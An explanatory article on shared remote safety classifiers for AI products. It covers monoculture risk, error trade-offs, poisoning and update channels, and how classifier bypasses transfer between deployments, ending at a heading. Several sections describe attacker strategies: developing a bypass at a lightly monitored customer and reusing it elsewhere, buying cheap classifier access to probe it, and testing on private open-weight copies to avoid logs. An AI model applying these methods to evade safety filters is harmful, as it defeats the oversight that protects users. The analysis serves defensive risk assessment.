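# Shared remote safety classifiers: the risk of one bypass or one poisoning reaching many AI deployments

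## What is a shared remote safety classifier, and who relies on one?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a request, a response or both and judges whether they break a safety policy. Companies that build products on large language models (programs that generate text in answer to a prompt) often place a classifier beside the main model, because the main model will sometimes answer requests that the company wants it to refuse. Many of these companies do not train the classifier themselves. They send their text over the internet to a classifier that another organisation trains, updates and runs for many companies. A shared classifier is a safety classifier that many deployments (products or services that use an AI model) rely on, usually over a network. The operator is the organisation that runs it, and its customers are the organisations whose deployments rely on it.

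Sharing a classifier can give a small company a better filter than it could build alone, but it also exposes every deployment to the same mistakes at the same time. How far a failure spreads depends on what the deployments have in common, which varies widely between arrangements.

### The path of one request

Suppose a school runs a homework assistant. A pupil types a question, and the browser sends it to the school's server. The server first sends a copy to the classifier for the input check. If the question passes, the server sends it to the main model, which writes an answer. The server then sends that answer to the classifier for the output check, and shows it to the pupil only if it passes. One exchange takes two remote calls, and the classifier's operator receives both sides of the conversation.

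Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a commercial version of this path at the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's gateway sits between a customer's application and the companies that supply the main model. It runs each prompt and each response through Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier that Meta developed. The customer chooses which categories of hazard to watch and whether to flag or block text in each one. A blocked prompt never reaches the main model, so the customer saves the cost of generating a reply.

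The classifier may receive less information than the model it protects. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, its gateway extracts only the text of the most recent message, so the classifier does not receive earlier turns, attachments or the customer's standing instructions to the main model.

Some services leave blocking to the customer. OpenAI's *Moderation* explains that a developer can request safety scores in the same call that generates a response. The main model answers whatever the scores are, and the scores for the prompt and the answer come back with the answer, so the customer's own code has to withhold unsafe answers. If the customer streams the answer to the user word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated, when the user may already have read it.

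### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Classifiers return their verdicts in different forms. OpenAI's returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. In OpenAI's worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only violence is flagged. Microsoft's rates violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm each as safe, low, medium or high. Llama Guard gives no score. Mozilla.ai's reference page *Llama Guard* describes its output as the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

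The system blocks a request or response when its risk score is above a set threshold. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) write this as a rule in which the text *y* passes if its risk score *S(y)* is at most the threshold *τ*, and otherwise the user gets nothing. They define the false negative rate as the probability that a harmful text passes, and the false positive rate as the probability that a harmless text is blocked. The table shows how raising the threshold increases the first rate and lowers the second, using invented counts for 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

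| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 9,405 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 9,890 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier misses only 5 harmful requests, but 495 of its 590 blocks fall on harmless ones because harmless requests are much more common. Raising the threshold to 0.8 nearly eliminates these wrongful blocks but lets 40 harmful requests through. Kumar and colleagues argue that every guardrail has this trade-off. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they compare, so their rankings deserve some caution, but the trade-off holds for any imperfect score.

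Measured error rates also depend heavily on the test. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page reports a false positive rate of 2.8% on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (XSTest) and 12.6% on another (OR-Bench).

Customers who keep Microsoft's default setting share a filtering threshold as well as a model. The default filters content rated medium severity or above in all four categories, in both prompts and responses.

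### Three kinds of sharing

In the simplest arrangement, many companies call one hosted service. OpenAI's Moderation API (an API is an interface through which one program calls another) works this way, and so do the content filters of the large cloud companies. Customers of the same service share the classifier's blind spots, its updates, its outages and the place where their text is sent. Some customers never chose to share a classifier. Microsoft, for example, applies default safety policies, including content filtering, to every OpenAI model it sells through Azure, its cloud platform, except the Whisper speech models.

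A developer can also guard its own model with its own classifier on every platform that sells the model, as Anthropic does with the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, so customers who buy the model from a cloud company get the developer's safeguard with it. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, which is weaker evidence than a contract, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs for Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue on its own infrastructure, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and access. Under this arrangement, a bypass, meaning a way of wording or formatting harmful content so that the classifier lets it through, threatens the model's users whichever company sold them access. An outage spreads as widely only if the sellers all depend on the same running copy of the classifier. Neither affects products built on other developers' models.

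Developers can also distribute a classifier by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can run a private copy. Copies with identical weights and settings make the same mistakes, but a crash on one company's server leaves the other copies running. The copies also don't receive a common update, so a later version, whether corrupted or repaired, affects only those who install it.

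The copies need not enforce the same rules. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open-weight classifier that applies whatever written policy the customer supplies, so two customers can run the same weights under different policies. They would still share any weakness in how the model reads text. Some users of open-weight classifiers also share a hosted copy instead of running their own. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a local service for the university's developers, and the Llama Guard that Liao describes runs on Cloudflare's machines for Cloudflare's customers. Users of a hosted copy share its outages as well as its blind spots. Working out what a failure would reach therefore requires knowing who runs the copy, not just which model it is.

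### How widely companies use these services, and why

The best-documented case is an older service, Perspective, a free classifier for toxic comments from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Its users included the New York Times, Le Monde, El País, the gaming platform FACEIT and OpenWeb, a comment host with 100 million active users a month. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number as the service's peak but takes it from Jigsaw, so the operator is the only source for the figure.

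They also found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. A tool for newspaper comment sections had thus become part of how developers built and evaluated AI systems. Perspective mostly scored text that people wrote, so its traffic shows how large a shared classifier can grow, but not how many AI deployments relied on it.

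No comparable figure is public for the services that AI products call today. OpenAI and Microsoft name customers but give no totals. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) mentions the writing assistant Grammarly and the voice company ElevenLabs, which combines the API with its own filters. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* lists Microsoft's own Bing, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, along with the energy company Shell and a school chatbot that nearly 1,500 South Australian students tried. Use of open-weight classifiers is harder to count, because a download does not show how many products the copy protects. The share of AI deployments that depend on any one classifier is therefore unknown.

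The reasons for choosing a shared classifier are better documented. One is price. Perspective was free for as long as it ran, and OpenAI's service is free within rate limits. When OpenAI launched the free service in 2022, it limited it to text that its own models had generated, but by 2024 it was offering the service to all developers. Another reason is expertise. OpenAI's launch statement contrasted a single API call with the "extensive process" of building and maintaining a classifier, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still presents a home-made filter as the alternative to its free one. An official at South Australia's education department told Microsoft that the department could not have moved so quickly without the ready-made filter.

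Perspective was appealing partly because it responded in 100 milliseconds. Hartmann and colleagues add Google's standing and a network effect: once enough researchers had used Perspective, others used it to keep their results comparable. They say it became the standard without necessarily being the most valid or best-performing tool. If the same is true of AI deployments, a classifier's wide use is poor evidence of its quality.

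These reasons can also stop applying. Pereira's *SafeChat* describes how the delivery company DoorDash handled more than 4 million chat messages a day between customers and couriers. Its engineers first ran a free moderation API for a couple of months, without acting on the results, to learn what unsafe messages looked like. They then trained a small classifier on the data they had collected. It returns a result within about 100 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for a large language model, and costs nothing per call. Fewer than 10% of messages go on to a large model for further checking. DoorDash had enough messages and engineers to make this worthwhile, but it kept using a commercial service to check images.

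### What an attacker could aim at

A shared classifier has five parts that an attacker could go after:

- The verdict. An attacker looks for a bypass, and every deployment with the same weights and a similar threshold may be open to it.
- The training data. Examples change verdicts: OpenAI reports that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier model's accuracy measure for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Outside text can enter here too. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* invites customers to volunteer samples of their content, which staff may review and use to improve the models.
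- The update channel. A new version changes the verdicts of every customer of a hosted service at once. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public list of changes, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a re-scoring of one standard set of prompts in which the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. OpenAI plans continuous upgrades and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them.
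- The network call. A classifier protects nothing if its answer does not arrive. OpenAI's service can return an error in place of scores, and Databricks allows two attempts of 15 seconds each. After that a deployment must either fail open, letting the content through, or fail closed, blocking it.
- The stored traffic. A shared classifier collects sensitive text from many customers in one place.

The last item matters however well the classifier judges. People type medical worries, business secrets and accounts of self-harm into AI products. A thief who breaks into the operator's systems may get every customer's conversations, rather than only those on one customer's server.

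How much an attacker could steal depends on what the operator stores. OpenAI says that it doesn't retain content sent to its standalone moderation endpoint or use it for training. Most of its other endpoints, including those for chat, keep logs for up to 30 days by default, and these logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. The 30-day default presumably applies when a customer requests safety scores as part of a generation call.

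Microsoft likewise states that it does not store prompts or completions for content filtering. But Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, writes in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that the service around the filter retains data for abuse detection for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. All of these are the operators' own descriptions of their practice. Even if they are accurate, the text still passes through the operator's machines, and an intruder who could watch the live traffic could read it without a stored copy.

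Customers sometimes build the archive themselves. Databricks advises them to point all guardrails of one type at a single classifier and log every request and response in one table, which they can use to audit and tune the classifier. This pooling happens within one company's account, across its own deployments. For a guardrail that removes personal details, though, the table would hold the names, addresses and card numbers that the guardrail removes everywhere else.

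## Does sharing one classifier raise or lower the total risk?

Putting many deployments behind one classifier changes both how often failures happen and how many deployments fail together. Security researchers have debated this tradeoff for more than twenty years under the name "monoculture", a population of systems that share a component and therefore its weaknesses. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of one variety.

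### The argument from software

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. It cited NIMDA and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

Spare copies don't help against this kind of failure. A backup generator protects a hospital because two generators are unlikely to break down by chance on the same day, but a backup computer with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore called for variety as well as spares, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. They also claimed that the risk to critical infrastructure was growing faster than the number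 of computers.

Their report relies on principle and a few famous worms, and does not measure how much less damage a mixed population would have suffered. Its publisher, a trade association, had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, although the authors reached their conclusions independently. There was also commercial pressure against the report. According to *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018), Geer's employer, a supplier to Microsoft, fired him for publishing it.

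Hernandez-Castro and Rossman tried to quantify monoculture using the effective number of species, a measure from ecology. If *pᵢ* is the market share of product *i*, the measure is *D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*). Four products with equal shares give 4, and a single product gives 1. Desktop operating systems in June 2013 gave 1.386. The 500 fastest supercomputers gave 1.269. Their dominant operating system was free and open-source, so a monoculture can exist without a monopolist. No one can do the same calculation for safety classifiers without their market shares.

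The comparison with worms is limited because a worm spreads from one computer to others by itself, while someone has to use a classifier bypass against each deployment. Posting the bypass on a public forum may be enough to spread it, though.

### A shared algorithm with no attacker

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* whether a shared algorithm can do harm without an attack or sudden change in conditions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with accuracy *θ*<sub>H</sub>, or use an algorithm's ranking, with accuracy *θ*<sub>A</sub>. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The firms' own rankings have independent errors, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking and the same errors.

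They prove that for any *θ*<sub>H</sub> there is some higher *θ*<sub>A</sub> at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own lists. This is because the second firm, when it shares a list, takes the next name on a ranking that may be wrong, whereas its own list would add an independent opinion.

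The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list is still better, on average, than the second name on the same list.
- The firm that hires second does better when the first firm chose from a less accurate list.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett-Luce model, which is also standard, the first condition never holds and sharing has no effect. The losses in the worked examples are small. In one example with two firms, the loss is about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 instead of 0.552.

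Little of this proof applies to safety classifiers, because it depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Once one firm hires a candidate, the other cannot, but an attacker who uses a bypass on one deployment can still try it on the next. The conflict between private and common interests does apply, in that each firm makes the best choice for itself and both end up worse off.

### One hundred deployments

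The same gap appears with bypasses. Suppose there are 100 deployments, and each has a 5% chance of a bypass in a given year. If each has its own classifier and the failures are independent, about 5 deployments fail. If all 100 share one equally reliable classifier, there is a 95% chance that none fails and a 5% chance that all 100 do.

The average is 5 failures a year in both cases. With separate classifiers, the chance that 10 or more deployments fail is about 3%, and the chance that all 100 fail is 0.05<sup>100</sup>, which is effectively zero. With the shared classifier, the chance that all 100 fail is 1 in 20.

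If 100 failures are exactly 20 times as bad as 5, the two arrangements do equal harm on average. Widespread failures may be worse than that, because they can overwhelm the people who respond to incidents and leave users with no safe product to switch to. One way to represent this is to let harm grow with the square of *N*, the number of deployments that fail. The expected harm is then the square of the average plus the variance:

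- Separate classifiers: 5² + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 25 + 4.75 = 29.75.
- One shared classifier with failure chance *q*: 100² × *q* = 10,000*q*.

At *q* = 5%, the shared classifier's expected harm is 500. This falls to the level of the separate classifiers only when *q* is about 0.3%, so the shared classifier has to fail about 17 times less often than each separate one.

A customer deciding alone would compare *q* only with its own 5% risk, so it would join if *q* were 4%. If every customer did so, each would be safer, but the total expected harm would rise from 29.75 to 400. The same conflict arises for any *q* between 0.3% and 5%.

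An intermediate option is to divide the 100 deployments evenly among *k* independent classifiers. If each classifier has a 5% chance of failure, the expected harm is 25 + 475/*k*, which is 500 for one classifier, 262.5 for two, 120 for five and 72.5 for ten. In this example, the 50% limit that Geer and colleagues proposed would therefore cut the expected harm by nearly half, and using five classifiers would cut it by about three-quarters.

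### When the attacker chooses the target

Sharing a classifier can make a bypass more likely, because attackers can choose where to spend their effort. The calculation so far leaves this out by assuming the same chance of a bypass however many deployments share the classifier. Suppose finding a bypass costs 50,000 dollars of work, and the bypass is worth 1,000 dollars for each deployment it opens. An attacker who breaks a classifier used by one deployment spends 50,000 dollars to gain 1,000, so no one who wants money will try. Breaking a classifier shared by 100 deployments brings in 100,000 dollars, a profit of 50,000.

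The two arrangements then no longer have the same 5% chance of failure, because this attacker concentrates on the shared classifier and leaves the separate ones alone. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman similarly interpret low diversity as a sign that investing in sophisticated attacks brings large rewards.

In this example, an attack becomes profitable once more than 50 deployments share a classifier. The attacker would only break even against either of two classifiers with 50 deployments each, and would lose money attacking any of five with 20 each. Alternatively, the operator of a single shared classifier could make it harder to break, and attacking it would also be unprofitable if a bypass cost more than 100,000 dollars to find.

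The result assumes that a small company's classifier is as hard to break as a large operator's. If a home-made filter costs only 500 dollars to bypass, each of the 100 is worth attacking. An attacker who breaks them all makes 100 × (1,000 − 500) = 50,000 dollars, the same profit as from the shared classifier.

An attacker's choice of target also depends on motive. Someone who wants a reputation for breaking things will prefer a famous target, however many customers it has. An attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs only one deployment, and will look for the weakest one they can reach.

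### The case for sharing

One advantage of a shared classifier is fast repair. The operator of a hosted classifier can update the model once, and every customer has the repair at the next request. Patches that users must install themselves can take much longer to reach everyone. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old, but many users had not installed it. In 2003, Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, and Geer and colleagues thought few users could keep up. Some organisations also delayed patches because they feared the repair would break something else.

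Fast repair can make up for poor reliability. Suppose harm is proportional to the square of the number of failed deployments times the number of days they stay open to the bypass. Suppose also that the shared classifier fails as often as a separate one, 5% of the time, but its operator repairs it in 5 days, while companies working alone take 84. The expected harm is 500 × 5 = 2,500 for the shared classifier and at most 29.75 × 84 = 2,499 for the separate ones, which reach that figure only if all their failures happen at the same time. Repairing a bypass about 17 times faster therefore reduces expected harm roughly as much as suffering one 17 times less often.

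The operator can also see attacks that no single customer would notice. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts to find a bypass could spread them over 100 deployments, making 10 at each. A customer could easily overlook 10 unusual requests, but the operator receives all 1,000. If one customer reports a successful bypass, the operator can repair the classifier before the attacker reaches the others. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) similarly suggest in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when every result comes from one algorithm than when results come from many interacting algorithms.

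By definition, the classifier scores a successful bypass as harmless, so the operator mostly has to rely on failed attempts and customers' reports. Deleting text after scoring it, as OpenAI says it does for its standalone moderation service, protects customers' privacy but leaves the operator with less to search when it learns of a new bypass.

Sharing also pools money and skill. If 100 companies can each spend 20,000 dollars a year on filtering, none of them can hire a full-time specialist. Together they have 2 million dollars, which could pay for a team of engineers and for outsiders to test their work. Geer and colleagues offer some support for this, although they wrote against monoculture. They thought a society could protect a few unique and essential systems by concentrating trained people around them, though they expected it to be hard to find enough such people. They saw the danger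 mainly at the edges of the network, where ordinary users had powerful computers and little expertise. Filters built separately by 100 companies resemble those users' computers, whereas a hosted classifier is more like one of the essential systems.

Neither work studied safety classifiers, so neither shows how large the advantages are for them. An operator that repairs its classifier slowly, ignores customers' reports or keeps the savings as profit would give customers the shared risk without the benefits.

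### What the critics of the monoculture argument show

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They mainly discuss hiring, and more briefly lending and other decisions. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that because the number of jobs is fixed, employers who all use the same hiring algorithm change which candidates go without work, but not how many. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people are left without work under any mix of algorithms. They are responding to the common worry that a candidate rejected by one employer would then be rejected by all of them.

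That answer does not hold for safety classifiers, because the number of deployments that one bypass can open is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that such settings differ. They give the example of film awards, where one actor could win every prize if every jury used the same ranking.

Their discussion of gaming, or raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure, is closer to bypasses. They describe a model in which gaming works best when everyone faces a single test, but they add that a candidate facing many different tests can still pick one to game. They also suggest that a single algorithm that averages the scores of many algorithms can make gaming less worthwhile.

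Hedden and Raghavan tested the accuracy of this kind of pooled algorithm, which they call an ensemble, in simulated hiring markets with 1,000 candidates. When the single shared algorithm was only as accurate as each of the separate ones, the separate ones chose better candidates. The ensemble did slightly better than the separate algorithms because it used all the available information in every decision. By analogy, an operator could run several different models behind one service. They doubt that ensembles are always practical, since someone has to gather the information and build the models that the separate firms would have produced.

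*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is also fairly reassuring about hiring. It calculates the most a market can lose when firms follow their own interests, and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. Results like these concern firms looking for good candidates, so we can infer little from them about an attacker looking for a flaw.

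In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack on a company network of 2,003 computers. In one version, every computer ran the same edition of each program. In another, the computers ran a mixture of ten independently written editions. The attacker broke into some computers and spread from there to others.

When the attacker could exploit every flaw, the quality of the software decided the outcome:

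- If the varied programs were as likely to contain a flaw as the uniform ones, the damage was almost the same.
- If they were half as likely to contain one, variety in applications, libraries and operating systems together cut the number of compromised applications by 39%.
- If they were twice as likely to contain one, the damage was 1.5 times as great as with the uniform software.

With variety, this attacker still needed almost ten times the effort to break all the vulnerable software, because each edition needed its own attack. The damage also grew gradually as the attacker became more capable, whereas in the uniform network it jumped suddenly. Against a weaker attacker with only two working attacks per program, variety reduced the damage even without better software, but only with more than ten editions.

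Chen and colleagues used an invented network, and its computers could infect each other, unlike deployments behind a shared classifier. Their finding about quality is still a useful warning. If 100 companies replaced a good shared classifier with 100 poor ones, they could suffer more bypasses in total despite the added variety.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

Whether sharing is safer depends on how much more reliable the shared classifier is, how quickly its operator fixes it and how strongly its size attracts attackers. It depends just as much on how harm grows with the number of failures. The table repeats the 100-deployment calculation under four assumptions about how harm grows.

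| How harm grows | Expected harm, separate classifiers | Expected harm, shared classifier | Sharing is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure is as bad as 100 | 0.994 | *q* | 99.4% |
| In proportion to *N* | 5 | 100*q* | 5% |
| With *N* to the power 1.5 | 12.0 | 1,000*q* | 1.2% |
| With the square of *N* | 29.75 | 10,000*q* | 0.3% |

The top row applies to a person who wants instructions for one serious crime and needs only one deployment to supply them. With 100 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one fails during the year is 99.4%. With one shared classifier of the same quality, it is 5%. Separate classifiers give this person many different filters to try, although some deployments, such as a school's homework assistant, may be closed to outsiders. The lower rows apply to harms that build up across many products, such as large-scale fraud or harassment. For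 these harms, separate classifiers are safer unless the shared one is much better.

The calculation also assumes that separate classifiers fail independently. Correlation measures how much they fail together, from 0 if their failures are unrelated to 1 if they always fail at the same time. If each pair of classifiers has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected harm under the squared rule is 25 + 4.75 × (1 + 99*ρ*). At *ρ* = 0.2 this is about 124, so the shared classifier needs to be only 4 times as reliable as the separate ones to match their expected harm, instead of 17 times. At *ρ* = 1 it is 500, and using separate classifiers no longer reduces the expected harm.

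Independent defences are hard to achieve. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that models trained on the same data can all miss a case that the data leaves out. A hundred companies that train their filters on the same public examples may therefore have far fewer than a hundred independent defences.

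## When does a bypass found in one deployment work in others?

The 100-deployment calculation was based on the assumption that a bypass of a shared classifier works in every deployment at once. Whether it does depends on transfer, which is when an attack made for one system also works on another. Transfer is nearly certain between deployments that use the same classifier in the same way, less certain when their settings differ, and least certain when they use different classifiers.

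### The same classifier with the same settings

A classifier with the same weights and settings makes the same mistakes on the same text, no matter which company sends it or which main model will answer it. A bypass that works in one deployment should therefore work in any other that sends the same text to that classifier.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed the same classifiers in front of three different main models and sent each combination the same 100 harmful requests. WildGuard, a classifier from Allen AI, blocked all 100 in front of every model. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 each time. It missed the same 19 requests in all three systems because it gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same text.

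Some classifiers are less consistent. GuardReasoner-VL, which generates its verdict with some randomness, blocked 99 of 100 requests in one setup and 98 of the same 100 in another. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI, also does not always return the same answer to the same input. A bypass that only just works may therefore fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a text passes 90% of the time, an attacker who tries it once at each of 100 identical deployments gets through at about 90. A second attempt at the remaining ten gets through at about nine.

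Customers with identical settings may still send the classifier different text. Databricks' gateway, for example, sends only the latest message, while another customer might send the whole conversation. The difference can be larger when a product accepts images. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of Zhang and colleagues' 100 requests when they arrived as images, because both classifiers read only text. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 98 or 99. A bypass that uses images can therefore work against a customer whose product accepts them but not against a text-only customer of the same classifier.

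### The same classifier with a different threshold or policy

Suppose a harmful text scores 0.42. A customer with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through, but one with a threshold of 0.3 blocks it.

A bypass found at one customer is guaranteed to work at customers with more lenient thresholds, but not at those with stricter ones. Any text that passes at a threshold of 0.3 also passes at 0.5, but a bypass found at the most lenient customer may work nowhere else. In the invented counts given earlier for 100 harmful requests, 40 passed at 0.8, 15 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.3. An attacker who collected the 40 at the most lenient customer could therefore use 15 of them at the middle one and 5 at the strictest.

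Different thresholds give stricter customers some protection, because an attacker who sees only a verdict of "safe" from a lenient customer can't tell whether the text scored 0.49 or 0.05. Services that return scores weaken this protection, because the attacker can then see how much further to lower the score.

Some customers can also send a request to human review instead of passing or blocking it. Li and colleagues describe TypeSafe AI's recommended settings for Jev, which send a request to review at a probability of 0.35 and block it at 0.70. Under those settings, a text that scores 0.42 goes to a reviewer.

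A change of policy is harder to reason about than a change of threshold, because it changes the question the classifier answers, not just the cut-off. A text that passes under one policy may score high or low under another. Jev's customers write their own questions, and Li and colleagues tested it on four tasks. On one of them, ordinary moderation, Jev looked for harmful requests, and eight forgeries of its input got none of the blocked requests past it. On another, phishing detection, forgeries of the same kind got 19% to 29% of the flagged emails past it.

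The two tasks used different texts as well as different questions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the policy. Jev was also weaker on phishing before any attack, detecting only 62% of the emails. Even so, the results show that a classifier that resists an attack under one customer's policy may not resist it under another's.

### Different classifiers with a common base model or training data

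Two companies can choose different classifiers and still share weaknesses, because many classifiers are made by taking one of a few published language models and training it further on safety examples. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public classifiers. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and a fourth, from NVIDIA, has Llama 3.1 in its name. Two more were different sizes of Google's ShieldGemma, which is built on the Gemma model.

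The most detailed evidence on what similar models share comes from chat models, not classifiers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. It covered 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,329 jailbreaks, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and answered each one ten times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

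They measured similarity with harmless prompts so that the models' safety training would not affect the result. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats alike get similar lists. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts closest to it in one model, then did the same in the second model. They then divided the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models by the number that appear in either. If every prompt had 50 of its 100 neighbours in common, the similarity would be 50/150, or one third.

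They then measured how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, prediction was never poor when the two models were highly similar, but some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer. High similarity is therefore a good warning sign, but low similarity does not rule out transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

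This correlation could have another cause, so Angell and colleagues also made models more similar on purpose. In each of three pairs from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. The models became more alike, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the original. This is fairly strong evidence that similarity itself contributes to transfer. It is less clear whether the result applies to safety classifiers, because a classifier's further training may or may not remove the similarity.

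Classifiers trained on the same data may also share weaknesses. All ten classifiers that Young tested did worse on 145 newly written prompts than on prompts from published collections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young suspects the developers trained their classifiers on the published prompts. If so, the classifiers may have learned to recognise the same well-known attacks and have similar gaps elsewhere.

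The new prompts may also have been harder for any classifier, because many presented a harmful request as business or research. A fall in average accuracy does not show that the classifiers missed the same prompts.

Two classifiers must share some errors if their error rates on the same prompts add up to more than 100%. Qwen3Guard-8B was wrong on about 66% of the new prompts, so if a second classifier was wrong on 60% of them, both would be wrong on at least about 26%. Two classifiers that are each wrong on only 5% may have no errors in common.

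### Unrelated classifiers

A bypass is more likely to transfer between classifiers with different developers, base models and training data if it exploits an ambiguity in the request that any reader would struggle to resolve, rather than a quirk of one model.

Li and colleagues sent the same attacks to Jev, to five general-purpose language models acting as safety judges and to two classifiers from Meta. One attack added a single sentence to the request. Of the requests each model had blocked, this got 56% past GPT-6 Astra, 54% past GPT-5.6 Sol and 9% past Jev. The attack worked almost equally often on the first two, which are both from OpenAI, and much less often on Jev, which is unrelated to them. Li and colleagues warn that letting these messages through was not always a mistake.

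Classifiers from the same developer can also react in opposite ways. Another added statement made Meta's Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged. The same statement made Meta's Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag text, although its task was different: finding hidden instructions in text that a model reads. Attacks that make a classifier block harmless requests can also transfer poorly. Zhang and colleagues cite one in which images altered to do this to one classifier worked on others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time.

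Low transfer rates offer less protection against an attacker with many bypasses. Suppose each of 50 bypasses independently has a 3% chance of working on an unrelated classifier. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 78%. The chances are probably not independent, since a classifier that resists one bypass may resist others like it, so the true probability could be much lower.

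### Testing at one customer and striking at another

When a target uses a shared classifier, an attacker can develop a bypass against that same classifier through another customer's deployment, instead of developing it on a different classifier and hoping it transfers.

This is attractive to attackers because finding a bypass usually takes many failed attempts, which a careful company notices. Suppose a bank and the school with the homework assistant use the same classifier with the same threshold. The bank reviews blocked requests and suspends any account that has ten of them. The school never looks at its logs. An attacker makes 1,000 attempts at the school, finds one that works and sends only that one to the bank.

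The bank's log then contains a single request that the classifier scored as harmless, from an account with no earlier blocks. The school's log contains about 1,000 blocked requests and no harm that anyone would report. Neither company could connect the two events, even by reading its own log carefully. Only the operator, which received both sets of requests, could connect them by monitoring across customers.

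The least monitored customer is therefore a risk to all the others. A different threshold at the bank would help a little. If the school's threshold is 0.5 and the bank's is 0.3, a text that passes at the school may still be blocked at the bank. To find out, the attacker would have to test the text at the bank, where someone is watching.

The attacker can also become a customer. Li and colleagues consider this realistic for Jev, which costs $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, 10,000 attempts of 500 tokens each would cost 21 cents. Jev answers in about 0.7 seconds, so making the attempts one after another would take less than two hours.

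An attacker who can make cheap attempts may still fail to find a bypass. An automated search by Li and colleagues succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against the slower GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. A bypass probably takes mostly skill and time, and raising the price per call would do little to discourage a determined attacker.

If the operator has published the classifier's weights, an attacker can test bypasses on a private copy. The failed attempts then don't appear in the logs of the operator or any deployment.

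### Imitating a classifier from its answers

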